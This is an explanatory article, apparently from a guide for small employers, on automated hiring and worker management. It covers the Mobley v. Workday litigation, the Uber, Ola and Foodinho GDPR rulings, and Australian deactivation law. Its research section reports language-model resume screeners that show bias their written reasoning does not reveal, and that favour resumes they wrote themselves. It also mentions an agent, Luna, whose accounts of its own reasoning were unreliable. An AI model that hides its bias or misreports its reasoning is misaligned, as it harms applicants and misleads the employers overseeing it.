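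Every employer turned Mobley down. He says the requirements for one job, at Hewlett Packard, matched the work he was already doing there as a contractor. He applied for another, at the insurer Unum, at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected by 1:50 a.m. The timing suggests that software made the decision, but it doesn't show on what grounds. The software could have applied a simple rule about a required qualification.

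Dayton's BIN 1340 (2026), in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate*, cites figures the plaintiffs took from a Workday witness, who reported more than 356 million applications and 27 million job offers in 2024, or about 7.6 offers per 100 applications. If each application independently had that chance of success, about one in 2,700 applicants who sent 100 applications would get no offer. But Mobley's applications weren't independent, because he sent every employer the same work history, including any weaknesses in it. The rejections suggest that something in his applications counted against him, without showing whether it was his race, age, health or skills.

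Mobley's complaint named no employer as a defendant, probably because Workday was what the judge called the "common denominator" of the rejections. Against Hewlett Packard or Unum, he would have had only a rejection or two, which is almost no evidence of a pattern. Against Workday, he could use all of them. Experts say such lawsuits are scarce partly because applicants often don't know which employers use AI to screen them, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026).

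### Neutral rules with unequal results

Mobley's main claims are for disparate impact, in which a practice that looks neutral screens out a protected group at a much higher rate without sufficient justification. This is discrimination even if nobody intended it. For example, if software passes 60 of 100 applicants under 40 but only 30 of 100 aged 40 or over, the employer may have to justify whatever caused the gap.

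Hiring software can produce a disparity by age or race even if it isn't given either one. A graduation year is a good clue to age, and a degree from Morehouse is a good clue to race. To win, a plaintiff has to identify a specific practice and show that it caused a significant disparity.

A small shop has too few applicants for this check. If the software rejects all four older people who apply, it may be luck, since that would happen one time in 16 even if each had a 50% chance of passing. The owner therefore depends on tests the vendor has run across many customers, and she should ask for the results for jobs like the ones she is filling. Workday says it rigorously tests its tools for harm to protected groups.

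### How a vendor becomes the employer's agent

The federal statutes that Mobley relies on apply to employers and employment agencies, and Workday argued that it was only a software supplier. Judge Rita Lin dismissed his first complaint in January 2024 but let him revise it, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. She ruled on the revised complaint in July. At this stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks whether they would support a legal claim, so she did not decide how the software works.

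| Mobley's theory | July 2024 ruling | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Workday is an employment agency | Dismissed | It did not find candidates for employers |
| Workday is an agent of employers | Allowed | Employers allegedly delegated screening to it |
| Workday discriminated intentionally | Dismissed | Knowing about a bad effect is not the same as intending it |
| Workday's tools have a disparate impact | Allowed | The number and timing of the rejections made this plausible |
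| Workday helped employers break California law | Dismissed, with permission to revise | He had not identified an employer that discriminated |

The employment agency theory doesn't fit the statutory definition, which covers those who regularly procure employees for employers or jobs for workers. Mobley found the vacancies himself and first encountered Workday after he had decided to apply, so Workday was sorting existing applicants, not finding them.

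The agent theory starts from the statutes' definition of "employer", which includes "any agent" of an employer. Choosing whom to interview or reject is a traditional job of employers. Lin reasoned that if employers hand this job to another company, that company has to obey the same prohibitions, whether it uses recruiters or software. She contrasted Workday with a spreadsheet maker, which would have no part in deciding whom to hire even if an employer used its spreadsheet to sort applicants by birth date and remove everyone over 40. Workday's tools allegedly recommended some applicants and rejected others.

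The legal agent here is Workday, the company, so the ruling is compatible with the Restatement's view that a computer program is only an instrument.

Lin also tested Workday's position with a hypothetical vendor that secretly designs its tool to screen out everyone who attended a historically Black college. Workday's lawyer accepted that employers who didn't know about this could not be liable for intentional discrimination, so without vendor liability, apparently nobody would be. The example is persuasive, but it concerns intentional discrimination, a claim she dismissed in the same ruling. The gap in liability is smaller for disparate impact, because an employer can be liable for an unequal result that it neither intended nor knew about.

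### Chang's argument from the word "agent"

The legal background has changed since July 2024. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces these statutes, had supported Mobley in court, but in January 2025 it withdrew its guidance on AI in hiring. That April, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using disparate impact in enforcing civil rights laws (Bloomberg Government, *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*). Private plaintiffs can still sue, but under the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision (2024), courts may no longer defer to an agency's interpretation of a statute just because the statute is ambiguous.

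Chang (2026), in *Algorithm as Agent*, argues that vendor liability survives all this because it never depended on the EEOC. The argument has four steps:

1. Title VII, the main federal statute on workplace discrimination, covers "any agent" of an employer without defining the word.
2. The Supreme Court held in 1992 that an undefined term with a settled common-law meaning normally keeps that meaning.
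3. According to the Restatement, an agent acts on someone else's behalf and subject to that person's control, and both have agreed to this.
4. Employers engage Workday to screen for them and can reconfigure its tools, override their results or switch them off, so Workday is an agent.

The first two steps are well supported. Lin based her ruling on the statutes' wording and earlier appeals court decisions, without relying on EEOC guidance.

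Control is the weak point, because Chang's argument depends on the customers having some control, while Lin's reasoning depends on their not having too much. Lin did not apply the Restatement's test and asked only what function the employers had delegated. An earlier appeals ruling had held that individual supervisors are not personally liable, partly because their employers already control them closely. Lin treated Workday differently, partly because its customers allegedly did not have its tools under tight control.

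Workday can be its customers' agent and still have a real part in hiring decisions, just as a lawyer is her client's agent even when the client doesn't direct her professional judgment. But some of the powers on Chang's list are weak evidence of agency. Any customer can cancel a contract, for example, and an electricity company isn't its customers' agent. The power to set criteria and override results is better evidence, but Workday relies on the same facts to argue that its customers make the decisions. If customers direct the screening closely, it is easier to call Workday their agent but harder to show that Workday had a real part in the outcome.

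Chang also says that the judge, California's regulators and the plaintiffs' lawyers reached the same view independently. But the regulations and the current complaint both came after the judge's order, so they are weak confirmation of it. No appeals court has yet ruled on the theory in this case.

When a tool only recommends, Chang would ask how much weight the recommendation carries in practice. Suppose a shop gets 80 applications, the software ranks them, and the owner reads the top ten. The software has not rejected anyone, and the owner makes the final choice, but the other 70 applicants have lost their chance because of their scores. The vendor would probably count as her agent under Chang's test, and the judge's description of Workday's role supports that conclusion.

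### From one applicant to 15,000

In May 2025 Judge Lin preliminarily certified the age claim as a collective action, a lawsuit that other people can choose to join. This is the first of two steps, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). Both sides can then gather evidence about the group. After that, the defendant usually asks the judge to break up the group, and the judge reviews it more strictly.

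Workday objected that its tools affect applicants differently depending on the employer. According to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025), Lin found that the applicants still shared an injury, because each had allegedly lost the chance to compete on equal terms. Workday also warned that the group could include hundreds of millions of people. Lin replied that "allegedly widespread discrimination is not a basis for denying notice", HR Dive reports. More than 15,000 people have since joined.

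All of them depend on a disputed point of law. Two federal appeals courts elsewhere have held that the age discrimination statute lets employees, but not job applicants, sue over disparate impact. Lin disagrees, and in July 2026 she refused to let Workday take the question to an appeals court early, according to Mealey's *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026). A later appeal could still end the collective's claim without a ruling on whether the software was fair.

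The plaintiffs gained a second legal basis for their case on 22 June 2026, when Lin allowed claims under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act to go ahead. Workday had argued that the Act does not protect people outside California who apply for jobs elsewhere. Lin held that it could apply because Workday allegedly designed and ran the tools from its California headquarters. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, highlight her finding that Workday's liability under the Act comes from its own conduct. The plaintiffs therefore don't first have to prove that one of its customers is liable.

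In September the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify class actions over race, sex, age and disability. Workday opposed this on 10 November and also asked her to dissolve the age collective. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarizes both filings. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It says each customer switches on and configures the features, and the customer's recruiters decide whom to reject.

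The plaintiffs challenge three features. Candidate Skills Match compares a résumé with a job posting, Spotlight measures how well an application fits a vacancy, and Fetch finds past applicants for recruiters to consider. Workday says that two different companies built the features, using different data. It also says that most of the 15,000 have no evidence that any of the features was used on their applications, and that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data contained no ages, and gave no opinion on causation.

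The missing ages look like a serious problem for the plaintiffs, who need them to calculate a gap like the one between 60 and 30 passes. Workday also points out that the plaintiffs report the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had switched on a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because most applications fail everywhere, so both groups would produce rejections even if the software lowered applicants' chances. A useful comparison would need the success rates for each group of employers.

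Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. If she refuses to let the applicants sue as a group, they may still sue individually, but few could afford the statistical evidence.

### What the employer still answers for

Workday's defence that its customers made the decisions should worry those customers. They are responsible whether or not Lin accepts it, though Workday may share the responsibility if she rejects it. Lin noted in her 2024 ruling that employers cannot escape liability for discrimination by delegating hiring to a third party. If the vendor is also liable, a rejected applicant can sue both companies. A vendor's promise to cover the employer's costs would not stop the applicant from suing the employer.

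The federal statutes apply only to employers with at least 15 employees, or 20 for age discrimination. They apply to a vendor as the agent of a covered employer, so an applicant rejected by software for a job in a six-person shop may have no federal claim against either the shop or the vendor. State law often applies to smaller employers.

The *Workday* rulings may also offer little help to an owner who sets up her own screening. If she gives a general-purpose AI agent her criteria and asks it to rank applicants, its vendor seems closer to the spreadsheet maker than Workday is, though a language model exercises more judgment than a spreadsheet. Chang would not treat the publisher of a freely downloadable model as the agent of an employer that runs it. The applicant might then be able to sue only the owner.

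Customers can be drawn into a vendor's case without being sued. In July 2025 Lin required Workday to identify customers using the AI features of HiredScore, a company it had acquired. Workday could leave a customer out only by showing that the customer had received no scores or had never used them to screen anyone. The proposed classes now cover six years of applications. An owner can easily record which features are on, each score, and the reason for each rejection while a vacancy is open, but she would have little hope of reconstructing them six years later.

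### Experiments on automated hiring

Whatever happens in March, the lawsuit will provide little evidence about whether AI hires well. The best evidence on interviews is a field experiment, *Voice AI in Firms*, by Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel (2025). A recruitment firm randomly assigned 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs in the Philippines to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. In every group, human recruiters then assessed the interview and a standardized test and decided whom to hire.

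AI interviews raised job offers by 12%, from about 8.7% to 9.7% of applicants, although professional recruiters had predicted that the AI would do worse. The number of people who started work rose by 18%, and the number still there after 30 days by 17%. Of the applicants who had a choice, 78% picked the AI. Judging by the transcripts, the AI may have done better because it drew out more information relevant to the job.

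In the experiment, the AI asked the questions and people made the decisions, so the results don't support letting an agent reject anyone. The firm was also filling large numbers of similar jobs, but a shop can still copy the arrangement by having an agent ask every applicant the same questions and the owner read the transcripts. Luna's interviews were different because the agent also judged the answers.

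Evidence on AI as a judge of applicants is less reassuring. Researchers usually audit these systems by submitting the same résumé under different names. In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (2024), Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan tested three models that rank résumés by how closely their text matches a job description. They used over 500 résumés and 500 job descriptions from nine occupations. The models significantly favoured white-associated names in 85.1% of the comparisons and female-associated names in 11.1%. Each comparison covered many résumés, so the first figure doesn't mean that white applicants would get 85% of the jobs.

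Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks (2025) found bias in the opposite direction in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. They asked chat models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, whether to interview each candidate. In simple tests, an instruction not to discriminate seemed to work. When they added realistic details, such as a company description and an instruction to accept only the top 10%, interview rates differed by up to 12%, in favour of Black and female candidates. The models could infer race from a candidate's college, and their written reasoning did not reveal the bias.

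An owner therefore can't assume she knows which group a model will favour, and federal law also protects white men from discrimination. Deleting names from applications won't remove clues like Morehouse, and the model's explanations may not reveal the problem. Models may also favour applicants for reasons unrelated to protected groups. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Jiannan Xu, Gujie Li and Jane Yi Jiang, 2025) found that, in simulations of 24 occupations, candidates were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist if the screening model had also written their résumé.

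Developers have since replaced most of these models, so the effects will have changed in size and perhaps in direction. An owner can run a crude audit by copying a real application, changing only the name, college or graduation year, and having the agent score each version ten times. If the scores shift consistently between versions, she shouldn't use them, but finding no such shift rules out only large faults. With 20 applications, she could read them all, preferably before she looks at the ranking, since recruiters tend to follow biased advice once they have seen it.

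## Drivers dismissed by software at Uber and Ola

Derek Mobley has spent nearly four years in court trying to prove that Workday's software rejected him unlawfully. People in the EU can challenge software's decisions more directly. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal information, restricts decisions that software makes alone and lets the people affected ask how it made them. Drivers for Uber and its rival Ola relied on the GDPR in the Amsterdam courts. Their cases show how much a human reviewer has to do before a court will treat a dismissal as a human decision.

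### What Article 22 restricts

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without human intervention. A dismissal has legal effects because it ends a contract, and the article makes no exception for small employers.

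An organization may leave such a decision to software if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorizes it, or if the person has explicitly consented. These exceptions are little help to a shop owner with six employees, because she could hardly argue that she needs software to dismiss one of them, and an employee who fears for his job can't freely consent. Even when the contract or consent exception applies, the person can have a human reconsider the decision, give his side and contest the result. Article 15 adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

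Because of the word "solely", companies could easily avoid Article 22 if any click by an employee counted as human involvement. European guidelines therefore require more than "a token gesture", according to *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a draft guide from the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

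If the human review is real, Article 22 doesn't apply, and as the Amsterdam courts read the law, the right to an explanation doesn't either. An employer accused of dismissing people by software therefore has good reason to point to a human reviewer, as Uber did.

### Four drivers and two reviewers

Uber told four drivers that it had closed their accounts for fraud and that the decision was final. The frauds alleged in the 2021 cases included irregular trips and the use of software to manipulate the app, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021). BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's summary of the appeal, describes the procedure that Uber said it followed:

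1. Software called ERAF checked drivers' activity against dozens of rules and flagged possible fraud.
2. Two employees of Uber's operational risk team examined the case. Internal protocols required them to analyse facts beyond the software's signal.
3. Uber closed the account if they confirmed the fraud. The two had to be unanimous, as WageIndicator's *March 2021* notes.

The procedure Uber described is stricter than most small employers have. In March 2021 the Amsterdam District Court accepted this description and ruled that the decisions were not solely automated. *The Ola & Uber judgments* (Gellert, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) explains that the reason was partly procedural. In Dutch civil cases, a statement that the other side does not contest counts as proven, and the drivers had not contested what Uber said about its team. The court therefore did not have to examine what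 the two employees did. Gellert and colleagues considered the case clear-cut because a whole team had taken the decisions.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered the same team in April 2023 and reached the opposite conclusion for three of the four drivers.

| | Drivers 1, 2 and 4 | Driver 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Uber's message about the closure | No details of the alleged fraud | Described the behaviour |
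| Contact before the closure | No evidence of any | A personal interview |
| Court of Appeal's finding | Solely automated | Human involvement was plausible |
| Request for an explanation | Granted | Refused |

For drivers 1, 2 and 4, Uber could not explain how its employees had influenced the outcome. The court held that Uber had not shown their work to be "much more than a purely symbolic act", according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*. The court also had no examples or figures for cases in which the Krakow team had contacted a driver after a temporary block and then based its decision on the conversation.

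Uber had to prove that its reviewers had studied each file carefully, but it could describe only the procedure. The court did not find that the reviewers had done nothing, and they may have been careful. If a conscientious reviewer leaves no record of her reasoning, her organization will also struggle to prove that she studied the file.

Driver 3's interview seems to have made the difference. An interview should matter, because software can detect a long detour, but the driver may be the only person who knows that the road was closed. Still, an interview can be as meaningless as a click if the interviewer has already decided. The court treated Uber's undisputed statement that the interview took place as enough to make human involvement plausible, which is a fairly low bar.

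Uber had to give the three drivers who won the data behind their account closures and explain the automated decisions, but it did not have to give them their work back. In October 2023 a court found that Uber had not complied and ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). At that daily rate, €584,000 equals 146 days of delay.

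Six other drivers had won a stronger remedy in February 2021, when the District Court ordered Uber to reopen their accounts within a week. One of them, Abdifatah Abdalla, said Uber had accused him of sharing his account after the app detected two sign-in attempts (Computer Weekly's *Uber ordered to reinstate six drivers fired by automated process*). ITV News' *Dutch court orders Uber to reinstate six drivers fired for app fraud* (2021) reports that this was a default judgment because Uber had not appeared in court. The ruling is a poor guide to what adequate review looks like, since nobody had presented Uber's evidence about its reviewers.

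### Deductions and fewer rides

Software can also cut a worker's income without dismissing him. When Ola's system classified a ride as invalid, it automatically deducted money from the driver's pay. The District Court held in 2021 that Article 22 covered these deductions because they affected the driver's rights under his contract. It ordered Ola to explain the main criteria for them. The court was not persuaded that Ola's system for allocating trips affected drivers significantly enough for Article 22 to apply.

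The Court of Appeal was more generous and granted most of the requests for explanations of how the software matched drivers with passengers and calculated fares and fraud scores, according to *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a Dutch commentary on the rulings (Metikoš, 2023). The companies had to disclose which factors the software considered and roughly how much weight each had.

Tom, the shop employee who lost Saturday shifts because of a note in the agent's memory, is in a similar position to a driver who gets fewer trips. He would probably have struggled under the 2021 reasoning but has had a better argument since 2023, especially if the owner never looks at a roster before the agent sends it.

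If she does look, he may lose the right to an explanation even though the agent's note determined his hours. Metikoš objects that an algorithm can be crucial to a decision that a person formally makes, and that the worker then has just as much need to understand it. He prefers the position of the Austrian data protection authority, which granted a request in 2020 although the decision was not fully automated.

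In a newer class action, the Dutch foundation Stichting WIE International argues in its summons, *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, that Uber breaks Article 22 every time its software sets a driver's pay or assigns a ride. Economists hired by the foundation have made a preliminary estimate that 48% of the drivers in a Dutch dataset now earn less per hour, with an average loss of €7,508 a year. If the court accepts the foundation's legal argument, many routine decisions about shifts and bonuses could need a human reviewer.

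### What an explanation must contain

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) settled much of the argument about explanations in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile operator had refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month phone contract because an automated assessment found her not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet, the company behind the assessment, told her that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting". It also sent her a score that showed very good credit standing, which made the refusal harder to understand.

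The court held that CK was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, however complicated the system was. A mathematical formula or a detailed account of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. She had to be able to understand which of her data the company had used and how. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result.

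For Tom, such an explanation could be as short as, "The agent gave you fewer Saturdays because of a note that you cancel them at short notice. Without that note, you would have kept both shifts." The law requires an explanation of the reasoning actually applied, but the agent's own account of that reasoning may be no more reliable than Luna's accounts were. The owner can test the explanation by deleting the note from a copy of the agent's input and having the agent draw up the same roster several times. If Tom still loses his Saturdays, the explanation is wrong.

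Uber had refused to explain its fraud detection because drivers and competitors might exploit the information. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled that a complete refusal was disproportionate. Under the CJEU ruling, a company that claims a trade secret must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see. A shop owner, by contrast, may not have the information at all, because the secrets belong to her vendor.

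### The fine of August 2026

The Dutch regulator fined Uber €824,990,000 in August 2026 for automated decisions about drivers between 2018 and 2022. The court cases had concerned a review that Uber could not prove was real, but here software blocked accounts with no human intervention, according to *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement from CNIL, the French regulator that received the original complaint. The software temporarily suspended drivers for suspected fraud, such as taking unnecessary detours. It also blocked drivers with low customer ratings, sometimes permanently.

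Uber is appealing the fine. Sterling reports in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that Uber says the suspensions were usually brief and that it never automated permanent deactivations. Uber adds that only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. The appeal may resolve the factual dispute over permanent closures. Uber's answer concedes a good deal about temporary suspensions, since a driver who can't work for a week loses that week's income even if a person later clears him.

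An owner could make the same mistake with a rule that looks cautious. Suppose she forbids her agent to dismiss anyone but lets it take an employee off the roster until she has time to look into a complaint. An employee paid by the hour would then lose pay before she has looked into it. She could instead have the agent flag the complaint and leave the roster unchanged.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. The new text would state that a company may let software alone make a decision even if a person could have made it, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026). The change was still a proposal when the regulator announced the fine.

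### Unfair deactivation in Australia

In Australia, the legal test for a dismissal is whether the worker was treated fairly, which matters more to most drivers than whether a person or software made the decision. In April 2020 the food delivery company Deliveroo emailed Diego Franco, a courier in Sydney, to say it was ending his contract because his deliveries were too slow. The Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal, ruled in *Franco v Deliveroo* (2021) that he was an employee and that the dismissal was unfair. Deliveroo had not told him what delivery times it expected, and it gave him no chance to respond before it decided. The Commission ordered the company to take him back.

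He lost on appeal in 2022. The Commission's Full Bench held that his contract made him an independent contractor, so unfair dismissal law did not protect him, however badly Deliveroo had behaved.

Parliament later closed that gap. Since February 2025, platform workers who are not employees can challenge a deactivation as unfair if they have worked through the platform regularly for at least six months. They have 21 days to apply. The Commission considers whether the platform had a valid reason related to the worker's conduct or capacity and whether it followed a fair process, as set out in a government code. If the worker wins, the Commission can order the platform to restore the account and make up lost pay.

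A platform can satisfy Article 22 and still lose a case under a law like Australia's. If two diligent employees had interviewed Franco and then dismissed him for missing a target that nobody had told him about, the dismissal would still have been unfair, even though humans made the decision. The Australian law also offers a way back to work, which the Amsterdam appeal did not. Article 22 is more useful to someone who doesn't yet know why he lost his job, because an explanation may reveal a mistake that he can challenge under another law.

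The Australian deactivation rules protect only platform workers, so a shop's own employees would rely on ordinary unfair dismissal law, as Franco first tried to do.

### A dismissal approved in two minutes

Suppose the agent proposes to dismiss Tom. It sends the owner a half-page summary listing nine late arrivals and two customer complaints, with an "Approve" button. She reads it for two minutes and presses the button, and the agent emails Tom his notice.

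She has more authority than Uber's reviewers in Krakow, since nobody can overrule her. But if Tom challenges the dismissal under Article 22, she will have to show what she contributed. She would probably lose under the Court of Appeal's reasoning, because she read only what the agent had selected, she didn't ask Tom about it, and the only record of her involvement is a click.

The two minutes are not decisive in themselves, as some variations suggest.

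| What she did before approving | Likely result on the Amsterdam reasoning |
|---|---|
| Read only the agent's summary | Solely automated, although she could have refused |
| Spent an hour checking the action log and time records, without speaking to Tom | Uncertain; it would depend on what she could show that she had checked and weighed |
| Discussed the lateness with Tom the day before and wrote down his reply | Probably a human decision, even if the approval itself took two minutes |
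| Decided first, then invited Tom to a meeting | Weak, if Tom can show that nothing he said could have changed the result |

The CJEU's 2023 *SCHUFA* ruling, about a German credit agency, makes the quick approval even riskier. According to a document from the Dutch parliament (Staten-Generaal), the ruling means that a decision based mainly on an automatically generated score counts as automated even when a person takes the final step. The agent's recommendation might be treated like such a score. The comparison isn't exact, because the agency and the lender in that case were separate companies and the court wanted to prevent a gap in protection between them. In the shop, the owner controls the agent and is responsible for the whole decision.

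The Dutch regulator's guide gives an example similar to Tom's. An algorithm flags a warehouse employee as an underperformer because he clocked in later than his colleagues, and a human reviewer notices that he had a dentist's appointment that day. The reviewer is useful because she has information the algorithm lacks. Andon Labs' staff also had information that Luna lacked when they told it about an earlier written warning. An owner who works beside Tom may have such information too, but it helps only if she compares the summary with what she remembers.

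The regulator also suggests monitoring how often reviewers reject the algorithm's result, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator seeks input on meaningful human intervention in algorithmic decisions*. This would have given Uber some of the figures it lacked. An owner who considers one dismissal a year has too few cases for a meaningful rejection rate, but she could track how often she rejects the agent's proposals on leave, warnings and shifts. If she has approved all of the last 60, either the agent's proposals are very good or she has stopped checking them.

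For the dismissal itself, she needs a record of Tom's individual case. She could turn off the "Approve" button for dismissals and write the decision herself after meeting him, noting what he said, which of the nine late arrivals she checked, and why a warning would not be enough. That might take an hour. In the meeting, Tom might tell her, before the notice goes out, that the agent had changed his shift on three of the nine dates without telling him.

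## Scoring couriers: the Italian case against Foodinho

An agent that counts Tom's late arrivals has begun to score his performance. Foodinho, the Italian subsidiary of the Spanish delivery service Glovo, used software to score tens of thousands of couriers, and the scores determined who could book shifts first. Italy's data protection authority fined the company in 2021 and again in 2024, and its decisions describe the scoring formula in unusual detail.

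### What went into the score

Couriers booked shifts, called slots, from a calendar in an app. At the time of an inspection in July 2019, couriers with higher scores saw the calendar earlier. The authority's first decision, Garante Privacy's *Ordinanza ingiunzione nei confronti di Foodinho s.r.l* (2021), lists five inputs to the score. Work at busy times and "productivity", which included accepting an order within 30 seconds, each counted for 35%. Customers' ratings made up 15%, completed deliveries 10% and merchants' ratings 5%. Only negative ratings affected the score.

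Foodinho later changed the formula. The second decision, Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 13 novembre 2024* (2024), describes four inputs, measured over the last 28 days on which a courier used the platform. The weights varied by city.

| Input | Weight in Florence | What it measured |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution | 45% | Orders delivered |
| Customer rating | 33% | Customers' feedback |
| High-demand slots | 17% | Time worked in the six busiest hours of the week, usually Saturday and Sunday dinner |
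| No-shows | 5% | Slots booked without checking in; cancelling a minute before the start cost nothing |

The software scored each input from 0 to 5 by comparing the courier with the others in the city. The lowest value became 0 and the highest 5, however small the gap between them. If customer ratings in the city ranged from 4 to 5, a courier rated 4 scored 0 on that input.

Booking opened on Mondays and Thursdays at 4 p.m., and couriers with high scores had priority. In Rome and Milan some slots filled every day, so couriers with low scores had to take what was left.

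### How a bad month outlasts its cause

Nearly half of the Florence score came from deliveries, but couriers needed shifts to make deliveries, and their access to shifts depended on the score. Suppose a courier called Marco is scored with the Florence weights under simplified rules. Making 200 deliveries in 28 days earns the full 5 points, as does working all 24 high-demand hours. Recent days count no more than older ones.

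| Period of 28 days | Deliveries | High-demand hours | Customer points | No-show points | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A normal month | 160 | 24 | 4 | 5 | 4.2 |
| 2. One missed slot and some poor ratings | 160 | 24 | 3 | 2.5 | 3.8 |
| 3. He books later | 120 | 12 | 4 | 5 | 3.3 |
| 4. He books later still | 80 | 0 | 4 | 5 | 2.5 |

The missed slot and the poor ratings lower Marco's score by less than half a point. From the third period on, neither counts against him, but he has lost shifts, and that keeps lowering his score. By the fourth period he makes half as many deliveries as before, although he works just as well.

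The speed of the fall is invented, and a courier in a city with spare slots could climb back. The real score also gave more weight to recent work, which speeds up both the fall and the recovery. In 2019 Foodinho kept some places in every slot open to all couriers regardless of score. That would weaken the loop, but the company did not say how many places it kept open, and the authority concluded that they did not substantially change the system.

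### The search for a human reviewer

Foodinho denied that it made fully automated decisions, which Article 22 of the GDPR restricts. It cited an expert report that found 198 manual changes in seven days across Italy. The company had 36,545 active couriers in 2022. The authority replied that the manual changes adjusted existing scores and slots, and did not show that a person had awarded any score.

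Perhaps few scores needed correcting, but couriers had little chance to ask for a correction. They could see that they had received a thumbs-down, but not which customer gave it or for which order. A courier who suspected that a customer had blamed him for the restaurant's mistake had nothing specific to dispute.

The expert report also argued that employees, not software, decided to close accounts. But its search selected only records containing an employee's email address, so it would have missed any account the software closed by itself. An owner would make the same mistake if she checked her AI agent by rereading only the decisions she remembers approving.

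The second investigation followed the death of Sebastian Galassi, a courier who had a road accident in Florence in October 2022 while making a delivery. A Foodinho employee closed his account by hand to prevent others from using it, but nobody had checked what the software would do next. The menu of reasons had no entry for a death, so the employee chose "other", and the system automatically sent Galassi a standard deactivation message.

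Inspectors also found a second rating, fixed at 4.5 for every courier in Italy. It was left over from a business model that Foodinho didn't use there, and the company learned about it from the inspection. The rating apparently did no harm, but the authority treated Foodinho's ignorance of its own data processing as serious negligence. Foodinho argued that its Spanish parent owned the platform and determined how it worked, but the authority still held the Italian company responsible. An owner who relies on a vendor to know what the software records about her staff could be held responsible too.

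### Two fines for much the same faults

| | June 2021 | November 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine | €2.6 million | €5 million |
| Couriers affected | 18,684 | 36,545 |
| Automated decisions | No proper way to reach a person, give one's side or contest the result | The same |
| Information | Incomplete notices to couriers | Incomplete and contradictory notices |
| Risk assessment | No adequate one | No adequate one |
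| Monitoring | Location updated every 15 seconds, without the union agreement or official permit that Italian law requires | Location collected even with the app in the background, still without agreement or permit |
| Security | Staff could open courier data from other countries | Access across borders still too wide |
| Other breaches | Data kept too long, poor records | Facial recognition without a legal basis, less work for couriers who turned down orders |

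In 2021 the authority gave Foodinho 60 days to let couriers reach a human reviewer, state their view and contest a decision. The company also had to check regularly that the scores and the data behind them were accurate. GRC World Forums reports that the aim was to prevent errors and biases that might lead to a courier losing deliveries or his account. Foodinho also had to prevent improper or discriminatory use of customer ratings, and to check for this again whenever it changed how the algorithm used them.

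The 2024 decision repeated all three orders because Foodinho had made no significant change. It also required the company to train its reviewers and let them disregard the algorithm's result, so that automation bias would not lead them to simply follow it. The company also had to rewrite its deactivation messages, delete its facial recognition data and stop giving less work to couriers who refused delivery orders.

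The second fine was almost twice the first, but Foodinho also had almost twice as many couriers. The fine per courier was about €137, compared with €139 in 2021, so the second fine did little to penalize Foodinho for ignoring the first decision. Foodinho had challenged the 2021 decision in court, and that case was still open in December 2023.

A court in Palermo went further on discrimination than the authority had. In November 2023 it ruled that three of the four inputs were discriminatory: contribution, high-demand slots and no-shows. It did not include customer ratings, the input that looks most open to prejudice. A courier whose health or faith keeps him from working on Saturday evenings will score lower on high-demand slots, although Foodinho had said that its formula did not take age, sex, disability or religion into account even indirectly.

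### From scores to pay

Eurofound's *Milan Tribunal* (2026) reports that in July 2025 Italian authorities investigated a platform, which it doesn't name, that had offered couriers bonuses for working in extreme heat. Foodinho faced a criminal investigation the next year. In February 2026, Milan prosecutors placed it under judicial supervision, a preventive measure that affects how a company is run, on suspicion of exploiting its couriers. LaPresse (2026) reported that the allegations covered 2,000 people in Milan and 40,000 across Italy, with pay in some cases up to 76.95% below the poverty line. According to Eurofound (2026), the evidence included testimony from 39 migrant workers, and couriers received an average of €2.50 per delivery.

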